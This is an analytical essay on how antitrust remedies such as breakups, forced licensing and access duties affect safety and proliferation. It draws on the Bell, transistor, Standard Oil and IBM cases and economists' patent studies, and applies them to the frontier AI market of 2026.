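# Antitrust Breakups, Forced Licensing and Access Duties: Their Side Effects on Safety, from Bell and IBM to Frontier AI

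## What antitrust remedies are and how they could affect safety

Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) limits what companies may do to gain or keep power over a market. It covers price-fixing agreements, mergers, and the conduct of single firms that dominate their markets. An antitrust remedy is an order requiring a firm to do or stop doing something after it loses or settles an antitrust case. For more than a century, courts and regulators have used remedies to split up companies, make them license patents to rivals, and make them serve competitors on equal terms.

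Antitrust remedies are meant to promote competition, but an order that changes who owns a telephone network, or how many firms hold a technology, can also change how often the network fails and who can misuse the technology. These side effects matter for AI, where a handful of companies, called frontier AI developers, build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Some of those capabilities would be dangerous if used carelessly or with hostile intent.

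### Monopolization and abuse of dominance

In the United States, a case against a single dominant firm usually rests on section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it unlawful to "monopolize" any part of trade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, says courts apply a two-step test. They first ask whether the firm has monopoly power, meaning a lasting ability to raise prices or shut out competitors. They rarely find it where the firm has less than half of sales, and some courts have required much more. Then they ask how the firm got or kept its position. A monopoly won through a better product, better management or luck is legal, but one that rests on shutting out rivals, for instance through exclusive supply contracts, may be illegal.

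The European Union's counterpart is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a firm act, to an appreciable extent, without regard to competitors, customers or consumers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough to establish dominance. The Commission thinks dominance is unlikely below 40%. In 1978 the EU's top court accepted that the banana seller United Brands was dominant with a share between 40% and 45%. As in the United States, a firm may become dominant on its merits, but it may not abuse that position, for example by selling at a loss to drive out a rival.

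Safety claims often enter a case when the firm argues that it had a good reason for its conduct. The European Commission accepts that a dominant firm may refuse to make its product work with a rival's if doing so would compromise the product's integrity or security. The firm may also invoke a public aim such as product safety or network safety. It needs evidence, and its conduct must be proportionate. The aim should also come from legislation, official guidance or an impartial standards process, because the EU courts do not let a dominant firm decide for itself which rival products are dangerous. An order can include a similar security exception, which allows the firm to withhold access or information where sharing would endanger security or safety.

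A remedy follows either a finding against the firm or a settlement. In a US government suit, the usual settlement is a consent decree, which a court enters as a binding order. In the EU, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) lets the Commission impose remedies after finding an infringement, or make binding the commitments a firm offers. When the Commission accepts commitments, it does not have to prove an infringement and imposes no fine, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021). These settlements are about as common as findings. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* counted 57 decisions with a finding and 51 with commitments.

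The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in 2009, gives three goals for a remedy under section 2: end the unlawful conduct, keep it from recurring, and reopen the market to competition. Safety is not among them, though a judge can still consider it if someone raises it. That would most likely be the defendant, which has its own reasons to want a weak order.

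### Five remedies

| Remedy | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup | Split into separately owned companies, or sell part of its business | An oil company becomes several regional oil companies |
| Structural separation | Stay out of the markets that depend on a bottleneck it owns | The owner of a railway's tracks may not run trains on them |
| Forced licensing | Let others use its patents or other protected technology, free or for a reasonable fee | A copier maker licenses its patents to any rival that asks |
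| Disclosure or interoperability duty | Reveal technical information, or keep its products compatible with those of rivals | The maker of an operating system publishes the specifications that other firms' programs need |
| Common-carrier duty | Serve all comers on just, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | A telephone company connects every paying caller at published rates |

A bottleneck is a facility that other firms must pass through to reach their customers. In *Breaking Up Bottlenecks in Big Tech and Everywhere Else*, Carstensen and Bush argue for structural separation on the grounds that a bottleneck's owner, if it also competes in the markets on either side, has the means and the motive to favour its own products there. The standard example is the Bell System, the telephone group under AT&T. According to the economists Schnitzer and Watzinger, Bell controlled more than 85% of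 local telephone service, and equipment makers and long-distance carriers could reach customers only through its local lines. Bell also sold equipment and long-distance calls itself. Separating the local lines from these other businesses would remove the motive to favour Bell's own products.

Strictly speaking, only breakup and structural separation are structural remedies, because they change what a firm owns or may own. Forced licensing, disclosure and common-carrier duties are conduct remedies ("behavioural" in European usage), which leave the firm whole but govern how it behaves. The OECD's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022) notes that a divestiture is a one-off event that a firm finds hard to evade, whereas a conduct remedy often requires a firm to act against its own interest for years, so someone has to keep monitoring it. But a divestiture can destroy economies of scale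 or leave behind a company that cannot survive alone.

Courts and authorities seldom order structural remedies against a single dominant firm. *Structural Antitrust Relief Against Digital Platforms* (Hovenkamp, 2024) notes that when US courts do break up a monopolist, they almost always split it along the lines of an earlier merger. The EU regulation allows a structural remedy only where no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or where an equally effective conduct remedy would burden the firm more. The OECD reads this as making divestiture a last resort. *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* (Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher, 2020) rejects that reading and attributes it to the clause's convoluted drafting. It argues that the clause simply requires the most effective remedy and, among equally effective ones, the least burdensome. In practice, the Commission's decisions from 2004 to 2018 mostly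 used conduct remedies in antitrust cases and structural remedies in mergers.

Lawyers nonetheless discuss licensing, disclosure and service duties alongside breakups, because these duties can have some of the same effects. Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher classify them separately as access remedies, with examples that include patents, technical information, airport slots and gas pipelines. Each lowers a barrier that kept competitors out, so each may change the structure of the market even if no asset changes hands. The effect depends partly on whether any rival takes up the offer. Hovenkamp calls interoperability decrees "quasi-structural" and says courts should consider them after ordinary injunctions and before any breakup.

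For safety, the legal label probably matters less than what leaves the firm's control and whether the firm can get it back. A patent licence lets rivals use an idea that the patent has already made public. A disclosure order can give them secrets, which the firm cannot take back. Under a common-carrier duty the firm provides only a service, so it can still see who uses the service and, if the order allows, cut off customers who abuse it. A breakup may only put the same machines and engineers under a new owner, but it may also leave two companies each holding a copy of what one held before. Simple prohibitions, such as a ban on exclusive contracts, transfer nothing and raise few safety questions of their own.

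Access duties also need ongoing supervision. The OECD warns that a duty to grant access tends to fail unless the order sets the terms. Regulators therefore add price controls, requirements to keep separate accounts and non-discrimination rules, and firms litigate over what each of these means. The OECD thinks a sector regulator is better suited to this supervision than a competition authority. If an access duty included safety conditions, someone would need to supervise those too.

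### The cases

Most of the historical evidence comes from a short run of US orders:

- 1911, Standard Oil: breakup of the oil trust
- 1956, Bell: forced licensing of its patents
- 1956, IBM: forced licensing, and a duty to sell machines that the company had only leased out
- 1975, Xerox: forced licensing of copier patents
- 1984, Bell again: breakup, with the local networks as the bottleneck
- 2002, Microsoft: disclosure of software interfaces
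- 2025 and 2026, Google: the most recent decisions

The orders from 1956 to 2002 all came out of settlements, so their terms reflect what each company would accept as well as what the government wanted. This is a reason for some caution in using them to judge how a remedy affects an unwilling firm.

### Four safety outcomes

"Safety" covers at least four different things here, and one remedy can push them in opposite directions.

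**Reliability of service** is whether a service keeps working, for example whether calls connect, trains run and a hospital's software responds. A breakup can harm reliability by dividing responsibility. A company that runs a whole network is responsible for every fault in it, but when several companies run it, nobody may take responsibility for a fault where two networks meet until a legal dispute is settled. A remedy can also improve reliability by ending dependence on a single supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman make this argument for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They say that where one company or one location supplies a critical input, its failure can spread to critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

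**Security against attack** means protection from deliberate harm by thieves, spies or saboteurs. Interoperability duties add connections between systems, and an attacker might get in through any of them. Sharing duties increase the number of holders, and the shared material is only as secure as the least careful one. But remedies could also improve security. Competition authorities count security as part of a product's quality, as the European Commission does in its guidelines, and a monopolist can let quality slip without losing customers. If a remedy gives those customers an alternative, neglecting security starts to cost the monopolist money.

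**Proliferation** is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, some of whom may misuse it or guard it badly. It overlaps with security, since theft is one way a capability can spread, but a lawful order can also spread it. Forced licensing or disclosure could make proliferation worse by giving know-how to more parties. For AI, the extreme case would be an order to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

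An antitrust remedy might reduce proliferation. The U.S. Department of Justice lists as one drawback of access duties that rivals who can count on using the defendant's assets may stop developing their own. That would be a loss for innovation, but if the asset is a dangerous capability, it would also mean fewer independent copies. A firm that can rent a powerful model on fair terms has less reason to build one or to train its own on the rented model's outputs (distillation). It is unclear how strong this effect would be, and a rival that fears losing access may want its own model anyway.

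**Pressure to cut safety work in a race** affects what firms do before they release a product. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend another month testing and stay ahead. If a breakup or a forced licence turns one leader and several followers into near-equals, the developer may lose its place by taking that month, and testing is the easiest thing to drop. But forced licensing also makes winning less valuable, because the winner must share what it gains, so firms have less reason to cut corners to come first. Which effect is larger depends on how close the firms already are, how much of the gain the remedy takes away, and whether the firms expect the remedy before the race begins.

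### The frontier AI market in late 2026

As of December 2026, the most capable publicly available models come from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2023, Narechania and Sitaraman divided the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and found the chip and cloud layers highly concentrated. In their example, OpenAI's ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's cloud, using chips that Nvidia had designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market. Google sells computing to other companies and competes with some of them in models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. An antitrust order could therefore spread only the capabilities that the open models lack, since anyone can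 already obtain the rest.

Most businesses reach the closed models through an API, an interface that lets their software use a model without holding a copy of it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* gives an example of the bottleneck problem here. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to its Claude models after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. Anthropic had by then begun to offer its own coding tool, so it was competing with a customer that depended on it. The paper proposes a neutrality rule that would require developers selling API access to treat similar customers alike in access, speed, price and quality. The rule is close to a common-carrier duty, with an exception for security.

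As far as the public record shows, no court has held any developer dominant in AI models. On the available numbers, such a case would be arguable in Europe and hard in the United States. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator cites estimates that put Anthropic at 40% of API revenue, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and date from around the end of 2025, which makes them old for this industry. Taken at face value, they put the largest firm at the European Commission's 40% marker and below the 50% that US courts usually look for. The Commission adds that a high share may be fleeting in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, though one that stays high for years still counts. API revenue also leaves out chatbot subscriptions and companies that run downloaded open-weight models on their own machines. A court would have to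 decide whether those belong in the same market before it could find any firm dominant.

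## Patent studies: what forced licensing and breakup did to innovation at Bell

The Bell System went through both main kinds of antitrust remedy, forced licensing under a 1956 consent decree and a breakup in 1984. Economists have used patent records to estimate how each affected invention. Most of this work comes from a small group around Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer. Because the studies share methods and data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

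These studies count inventions and don't measure safety, so we can't tell from a rise in inventions whether telephones worked more reliably or products got more testing. The studies are relevant to proliferation, because they track who took up a technology once its owner had to share it. An antitrust authority would call it a success if hundreds of unknown newcomers built on a monopolist's inventions, but that result would be worrying if the technology were dangerous.

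### What the 1956 decree required

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment-making subsidiary, Western Electric. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, so it held more than 90% of the market. The government also accused Bell of refusing to license patents to competitors. It wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies, make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding, and make Bell license its patents for reasonable fees.

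The Department of Defense opposed this. It depended on Bell Labs, the group's research arm, which had worked on radar and enciphering machines during the war and now operated the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, recount how the department helped Bell to get the case frozen during the Korean War. The Secretary of Defense later wrote to the Attorney General that cutting Western Electric off from Bell would harm the nation's vital interests. In 1954 Bell sent the Department of Justice a list of concessions it could accept, with patent licensing as the only major one. The decree of January 1956 had the general shape of that list:

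- Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except for General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had cross-licensing agreements with it.
- Bell had to license its later patents for a reasonable royalty.
- Bell could not enter any business other than telecommunications.
- Bell kept Western Electric, and Western Electric kept its place as Bell's supplier.

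The government gave up the structural remedy it had asked for against Bell and took a conduct remedy instead because of a security argument. A House subcommittee reviewed the decree in 1959 and called it "devoid of merit".

The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Only 42% of them had their main use in telephone and telegraph equipment. The rest covered fields where Bell sold nothing, such as electronics, measuring instruments and machine tools, because Bell Labs also did a lot of basic science and war work. Economists can therefore compare the effects of free patents in a market Bell controlled with their effects in markets where it was absent.

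### Measuring follow-on invention

An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it in the new one, even if the earlier patent is free to use. Watzinger and colleagues therefore measured follow-on invention by counting citations to Bell's patents. Patent examiners add some citations, though, so a citation does not prove that the inventor knew of the earlier work. The count also misses inventions that firms keep secret, and it does not show whether anyone managed to sell the patented product.

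Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so simply comparing citations before and after the decree would be misleading. The economists therefore compared Bell patents with control patents from other firms. Each control patent had to share a Bell patent's publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. The economists used only Bell patents published before 1949, in case the lawsuit changed what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these 4,731 patents to 70,180 control patents.

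They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. These are the average citations per patent per year from other companies:

| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Control patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.020 |

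Citations to Bell's patents fell by about a quarter after the decree, but citations to the control patents fell more. If Bell's had fallen by as much as the controls', they would have ended at an average of 0.115 citations per patent a year. The actual figure was 0.020 higher, a gain of 17%, or about 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents over six years. The estimate is not very precise, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 28%.

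The later period starts in 1955, a year before the decree, because the licensing plan was already known by then. Bell had proposed it in 1954, and the *New York Times* reported on settlement talks in May 1955. From early 1955, Bell's pending patents also took unusually long to be published. Bell seems to have delayed them because patents published after the cut-off date could still earn royalties.

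The calculation is right only if citations to Bell's patents and to the control patents would have followed the same trend without the decree. Nobody can observe that, but there is decent evidence for it. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups attracted citations at almost the same rate. The economists also checked the three companies that the decree excluded and ITT, which already pooled patents with Bell. These four companies, which normally supplied 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, gained nothing from the decree and did not cite those patents more after it. A general boom in electronics would probably have increased their citations too.

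The 17% comes from the 2017 working paper. In the journal version, which has the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern, a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) repeated the comparison using the published article's design but without the transistor patents, and their coefficients imply an increase of 16% to 17%. The size of the effect therefore looks stable, at least in this group's studies.

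### Who used the free patents

Young and small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase, though they supplied only a third of all citations to Bell's patents. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of larger and older firms rose by 6%, too little to distinguish from zero. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that could offer patents of their own in exchange. Start-ups had no patents to trade, so they probably gained more than large companies did when the decree gave everyone a licence on the same terms.

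Watzinger and colleagues also checked whether the increase came from people who had left Bell Labs and taken their knowledge with them. They found that it came from inventors with no link to Bell, who cited Bell's patents more than before, while former Bell inventors and their co-inventors cited them less. People connected to Bell apparently had good access already, and the decree extended it to others.

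In telecommunications, however, the decree had almost no effect. The economists sorted the citing patents by how likely each was to be used in telephone equipment, and nearly all the extra citations came from patents with no such use. They attribute this to foreclosure, the use of control over one market to shut rivals out of another. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could now use Bell's technology for free to build a telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to, as a witness told Congress at the time.

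The foreclosure explanation assumes that free patents would have helped telephone equipment makers about as much as everyone else if they had been able to reach customers. Watzinger and colleagues doubt that there was simply less left to invent in telephony, because Bell kept filing telecommunications patents at the same rate as before. The foreclosure explanation also fits what happened after 1984, when Bell lost its captive customers.

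Watzinger and colleagues also counted all new patents by companies other than Bell, comparing narrow technical fields that contained at least one of the free Bell patents with neighbouring fields that contained none. Patenting rose by about 25% more in the fields with free patents. On this broader measure, there was some gain in telecommunications too, though a smaller one. The comparison is looser than the citation study because the fields with free patents had much more patenting to begin with, and the gap started to widen in 1953, two years too early for the decree to explain it. The economists attribute the early start to Bell's decision to license the transistor.

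Bell kept inventing after it had to give its existing inventions away, despite critics' worry that forced licensing makes firms stop. It built on its own patents somewhat less, but the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and its research shifted towards telecommunications, the only business Bell was still allowed in. But Bell was unusual. Regulators set its profits as a rate of return on its investment, which left it little reason to cut research, and it could still charge for new patents. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if other firms reacted as mildly. AI developers have no regulated return, so Bell's example is weak evidence that they would keep investing under a similar order.

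### Licensing the transistor

The licensing of the transistor is the nearest historical case to licensing a dual-use, general-purpose technology, one with both civilian and military uses that spreads to most of the economy. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, like the earlier vacuum tube, but is smaller, cheaper and more reliable. Physicists at Bell Labs built the first one in 1947. Nagler and colleagues quote the economist Richard Nelson as saying that by 1962 almost all new American airborne navigation, bombing and fire-control systems used transistors.

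Bell began to license the transistor in 1952, four years before the decree, so it was not legally required to. But the antitrust suit was pending, and historians think Bell's managers wanted to avoid drawing attention to the company's market power. Some of its engineers favoured licensing because they expected other companies to improve the device and Bell to profit from the improvements. Any firm could get a licence for a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5% of the transistor's selling price at first and 2% from 1953.

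A patent licence is of limited help to a firm that does not know how to make the product, so Bell also held symposia on the transistor. In September 1951 it invited the armed forces and inventors working on military applications to Bell Labs. In April 1952 it held a nine-day symposium for industry, attended by more than 100 people from about 40 companies, and took them to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. The visitors learned manufacturing techniques and much informal know-how that the patents did not contain. Bell also published the symposium material in books that engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook".

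The military got its briefing seven months before industry did, but the basic invention was already public by then. Bell had announced it in July 1948, and the two main patents were published in 1950 and 1951. The government could hold back patents for security reasons. During the Second World War it had used secrecy orders to delay 27 of the patents from Bell's transistor researchers. Nagler and colleagues leave these out of their analysis.

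They apply the matching method from the study of the 1956 decree to 72 transistor patents and find that citations from other companies rose by about 135% relative to the controls, beginning right after the 1952 symposium. The estimate depends heavily on which patents count as transistor patents. It was 52% in the 2017 working paper, which also counted patents by co-inventors of the transistor team. On either estimate, the effect was several times larger than for Bell's ordinary patents. Much of it also occurred in technologies far from the original patent, while little of the effect for ordinary patents did.

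When the 1956 decree cut the royalty to zero, citations to the transistor patents did not rise further. Access on standard terms seems to have mattered much more than the price. If this holds for other technologies, a developer who licenses a technology can do little to limit its spread by charging a moderate fee.

Nagler and colleagues obtained the attendance lists from AT&T's archives and compared firms that had gone to a symposium with those that had not. They express each group's increase as a percentage of the citation rate of the control patents:

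| Citing firms | Increase in citations | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a symposium | 612% | about one third |
| Did not attend | 99% | about two thirds |

The attendees responded far more strongly, which suggests that the teaching was valuable. But either they had chosen to come or Bell had chosen them, and a firm that sends engineers to a nine-day course on transistors probably already has plans for transistors. There were also few attendees, so most of the new inventions came from other firms. Firms that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licences still increased their citations by 112%. In their journal article, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022) conclude that the symposia and the licences both played important roles.

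This result is discouraging for efforts to limit proliferation. Bell's patents and books were apparently enough for a large number of outsiders to take up the transistor without hands-on training, so limiting such training to a few firms may not contain a technology once its documents are public.

The transistor also spread abroad. Sony, then a small Japanese company struggling to survive, applied for a licence in 1953 and received it in 1954. By 1957 it had a pocket radio on the market that went on to sell more than 1.5 million units. The 1956 decree also let foreign firms use Bell's patents for free, but it did not give them technical assistance from Bell, and Watzinger and colleagues find that it had a smaller effect on their patenting. This is a useful precedent for licensing orders designed with security in mind, because it separated permission from practical help and gave foreign firms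 only the permission. But a US patent has no legal force abroad, so a hostile government could read the transistor patents and copy the device without a licence.

The numbers warrant some caution, partly because the transistor was such an exceptional invention that no control patent really resembles it. To get around this, Nagler and colleagues also compared different groups of firms citing the same transistor patents. Citations jumped in fields unrelated to telecommunications and barely moved in telecommunications, where Bell still shut out competitors. This supports the main result. But the researchers cannot say whether licensing caused inventions that would never have happened otherwise or only made them happen sooner. Jack Kilby, who co-invented the integrated circuit, had learned about transistors at Bell's symposium, but someone would presumably have invented it eventually.

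Even delaying the spread of a dangerous technology may help, since it gives governments and other firms time to prepare. If the licences made the transistor spread some years sooner, refusing them would have delayed it by that long, but nobody has estimated how many years that would have been.

### The 1984 breakup

By the 1970s competitors were making much the same complaints about Bell as in 1949. They said it would not connect their equipment to its local networks, and new long-distance companies said it would not connect their calls. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, and this time it insisted on a breakup, again over the Department of Defense's objections. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells". AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The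 Baby Bells had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks, and they could not make telecommunications equipment. The split took effect on 1 January 1984.

Western Electric's share of the equipment that the Bell companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, as the Baby Bells turned to other suppliers. The number of firms making telephone equipment in the United States rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

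Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate the breakup's effect on invention by counting all patents by US inventors in a technical field, whether or not they cite Bell. The Patent Office sorts patents into subclasses, which it divides into narrower groups. Watzinger and Schnitzer classify a group as telecommunications if Bell had obtained at least five patents in it in the ten years before the lawsuit, and compare these groups with the others in the same subclass. In the subclass for transmitting digital information, for example, they compare seven groups where Bell had been active, including error detection and data-switching networks, with 18 where it had few or no patents, such as apparatus for Morse code.

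Up to 1981, patenting in the two sets of groups moved in parallel. From 1982 to 1990, it was 19.0% higher in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, with a 95% interval of 7.0% to 31.1%. That is about 1,065 additional patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents that US inventors received. By several measures, the average quality of the patents did not change.

These totals include reliability inventions, such as methods of detecting transmission errors. Someone could count them separately to see whether the breakup encouraged or discouraged them, but the count wouldn't show whether telephone companies used them. The record of outages after 1984 is a better test of reliability.

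The new inventors were different from those of 1956. Firms with earlier patents account for 63% of the increase, and most of these firms had already been working in the same subclass. The breakup seems to have allowed companies that had the skills but could not reach customers to compete. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that authorities considering a breakup today should look for such firms, because they indicate how much competition would follow. Several AI companies would fit that description, so a breakup could bring more contenders to the frontier quite quickly.

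The increase in patenting probably reflects a real increase in innovation, although the wide interval leaves its size uncertain. Firms might also have become keener on patenting, because a new federal appeals court for patent cases opened in 1982 and software patents had begun a year earlier. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore looked at research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell group. It rose from 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, and spending in related industries did not rise in the same way. Without software and data-processing patents, the increase in patenting is still 16.1%.

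Bias from the comparison groups is harder to rule out, because they are technical fields close to Bell's. If the breakup drew engineers out of those fields and into telephone equipment, the method would count one patent lost there and one gained in telephone equipment as a gain of two. If those fields also benefited from the breakup, the method would understate its effect.

The range of inventions widened too. The Patent Office divides each group into subgroups, and Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of these had at least one new patent in a given year. The number rose by 7.0% in Bell's fields relative to the comparison, and by 8.9% if Bell's own patents are left out. Patents in these fields also cited Bell's earlier work about a quarter less often. They conclude that Bell had tried too few different approaches before the breakup. Variety could help safety, since a flaw in one design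 is less likely to cause a total failure if other designs are in use, but it also gives regulators more designs to understand.

Comparing forced licensing in 1956 with the breakup in 1984 is informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the breakup. The 1984 decree also imposed an equal-access duty on the Baby Bells, and by the 1980s electronics offered equipment makers far more to work with than in 1956. These differences may account for some of the 19%. Watzinger and Schnitzer come close to treating the two decrees as an experiment in which forced licensing failed to open the telephone equipment market and a breakup succeeded. They note that regulators had tried conduct remedies on Bell for more than 60 years before the split.

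Foreign inventors also obtained more US telecommunications patents after the breakup, although part of the increase was existing technology that companies such as Ericsson and NTT now had reason to protect in the United States. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 its imports exceeded its exports by $2.6 billion, according to a 1990 government report that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. The breakup had opened a large market, and foreign suppliers grew by serving it, although no one had been ordered to hand over technology. A government that wants to keep a strategic industry at home would see that as a drawback, even if its consumers were better off.

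### Other breakups: Standard Oil and IG Farben

One breakup is a small sample, so Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis for Standard Oil, which a court split into 34 companies in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of pipelines and its exclusive contracts with railways to keep out competing refiners and drillers. They found that patenting in oil-related technology rose by 14.9% relative to similar fields, with a 95% interval of 5.3% to 24.6%. They argue that two such results, more than 70 years apart, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

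The Standard Oil estimate is the weaker of the two. Patent data from before 1910 mostly lack the owner's name, so the study could not identify Standard Oil's fields directly. Instead, it counts a field as oil-related if at least one patent from 1931 to 1940 has the word "oil" in its title or owner's name. A field that grew after 1911 had more patents in the 1930s, so it was more likely to be counted as oil-related. This could produce part of the increase even if the breakup had no effect. Mass production of cars in the same years also gave inventors a reason to improve petrol refining.

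The Bell and Standard Oil breakups were vertical, meaning they separated a bottleneck from the businesses that depend on it. Splitting one AI developer into two competitors would be a horizontal breakup. A closer precedent for that is IG Farben, the German chemical group broken up in 1952, which the economist Felix Poege has studied. The percentages from Bell and Standard Oil should not be applied to a horizontal breakup, because they measure what happens when excluded firms get access to customers. For AI, they are more relevant to a proposal to separate cloud computing from model development. Even there, someone would first have to show that the owner of the cloud business was using that business to shut out other developers.

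### Bell Labs after the breakup

The most common objection to the Bell breakup is that it ruined Bell Labs. The laboratory had produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and its scientists could work for years on questions with no obvious product. On the day of the split, the *New York Times* warned that the laboratory might lose funding and turn to short-term products. The objection matters for AI safety because much safety research, like basic science, may never earn back the money a company spends on it. A firm with a secure monopoly can afford such work more easily than one competing for customers.

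Part of the fear came true, as Bell and its successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected after the breakup, a fall of 24%. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the expected number from a "synthetic Bell", a weighted mix of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), whose patenting had followed Bell's before 1982. IBM is an awkward choice because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If IBM became more inventive once that threat was gone, the method exaggerates Bell's decline.

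The number of Bell's most important patents did not decline. Watzinger and Schnitzer define these as the 10% that later patents cite most, within each field and year. By this measure, Bell produced about 16 more top patents a year than its synthetic counterpart, an increase of 37% over its earlier average. They think the monopoly had held some inventions back. A dominant firm has little reason to launch a product that would reduce its existing sales, which economists call the Arrow replacement effect. In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer developed an answering machine, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. Patent counts also miss inventions like this one, which Bell never patented.

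AT&T also kept up its research spending, at least at first. *Fortune* reported in 1989 that this spending had grown from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and that roughly 10% of the Labs' budget still went to basic research. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science.

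This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but the objection is about the long term, and the patent data end in 1990. Prizes for work from the 1980s partly reward people and projects that the old monopoly had paid for. The larger changes came later. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs with its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, and the laboratory never regained its old standing. The decline may have started in 1984, when Bell lost the regulated local telephone business that had helped pay for research, or it may have resulted from later management decisions or the collapse of the telecommunications boom around 2000. The patent data end too early to show which explanation is right.

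Patents are also a poor measure of long-range science. Bell Labs produced information theory and radio astronomy, and a patent count doesn't properly capture either. The number of top patents could have risen even if the breakup had prevented another advance like information theory. It is fair to conclude that Bell's practical inventiveness survived for at least the first several years after the breakup, but the effect on its long-range science remains an open question.

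One hint about the pace of work comes from Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, who told *Fortune* that the laboratory's ideas were becoming products about 30% faster than before the breakup and that people there felt a greater sense of urgency. He meant this as praise, but patent and budget data do not show whether the time saved had previously gone to waiting or to testing.

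## Case histories: IBM, Xerox, Unix and civil nuclear power

Patent counts leave out most of what matters for safety, such as who repaired a machine and who had to act when a program failed. Case histories can fill in some of this by showing the sequence of events, what the people involved were trying to do, and how a legal order changed a company's daily work. They have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the order. Historians must infer this from memoirs, dates and the commercial pressures of the time, and they often disagree. They also tend to pick dramatic cases, so we know little about decrees that changed nothing.

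### IBM's 1956 decree

IBM dominated the market for tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data on punched cards. Showalter and Edelson (2025), in *Captured Innovation*, put its share at about 85% in the early 1930s. IBM leased its machines and refused to sell them, charged a single price for rental and repair, and restricted what customers could attach. The government sued in 1952, and IBM settled on 25 January 1956, a day after Bell. The order, which the U.S. Department of Justice publishes as *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), had these main terms:

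- IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, at prices reasonably related to the rent.
- It had to license its existing patents, and those it acquired over the next five years, for a reasonable royalty. Existing patents on punched cards and card-making machinery were free.
- It had to sell spare parts and manuals to owners and independent repairers, and for five years give outside repairers training equivalent to that of its own staff.
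- It had to move its service bureau business, which processed customers' data for a fee, into a subsidiary with its own name and staff. IBM had to supply competing bureaus on the same terms.

Some lesser-known clauses are more relevant to safety. IBM could no longer stop customers from experimenting with a machine, altering it or attaching other equipment. Its leases could still forbid interference that would make maintenance much more expensive, and it did not have to service an owner's machine that had been altered so much that IBM's ordinary repair staff could not maintain it.

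IBM also could not require customers to disclose what they would use a standard machine for. That was presumably harmless for tabulators, but an AI developer under the same rule would have trouble screening customers for misuse.

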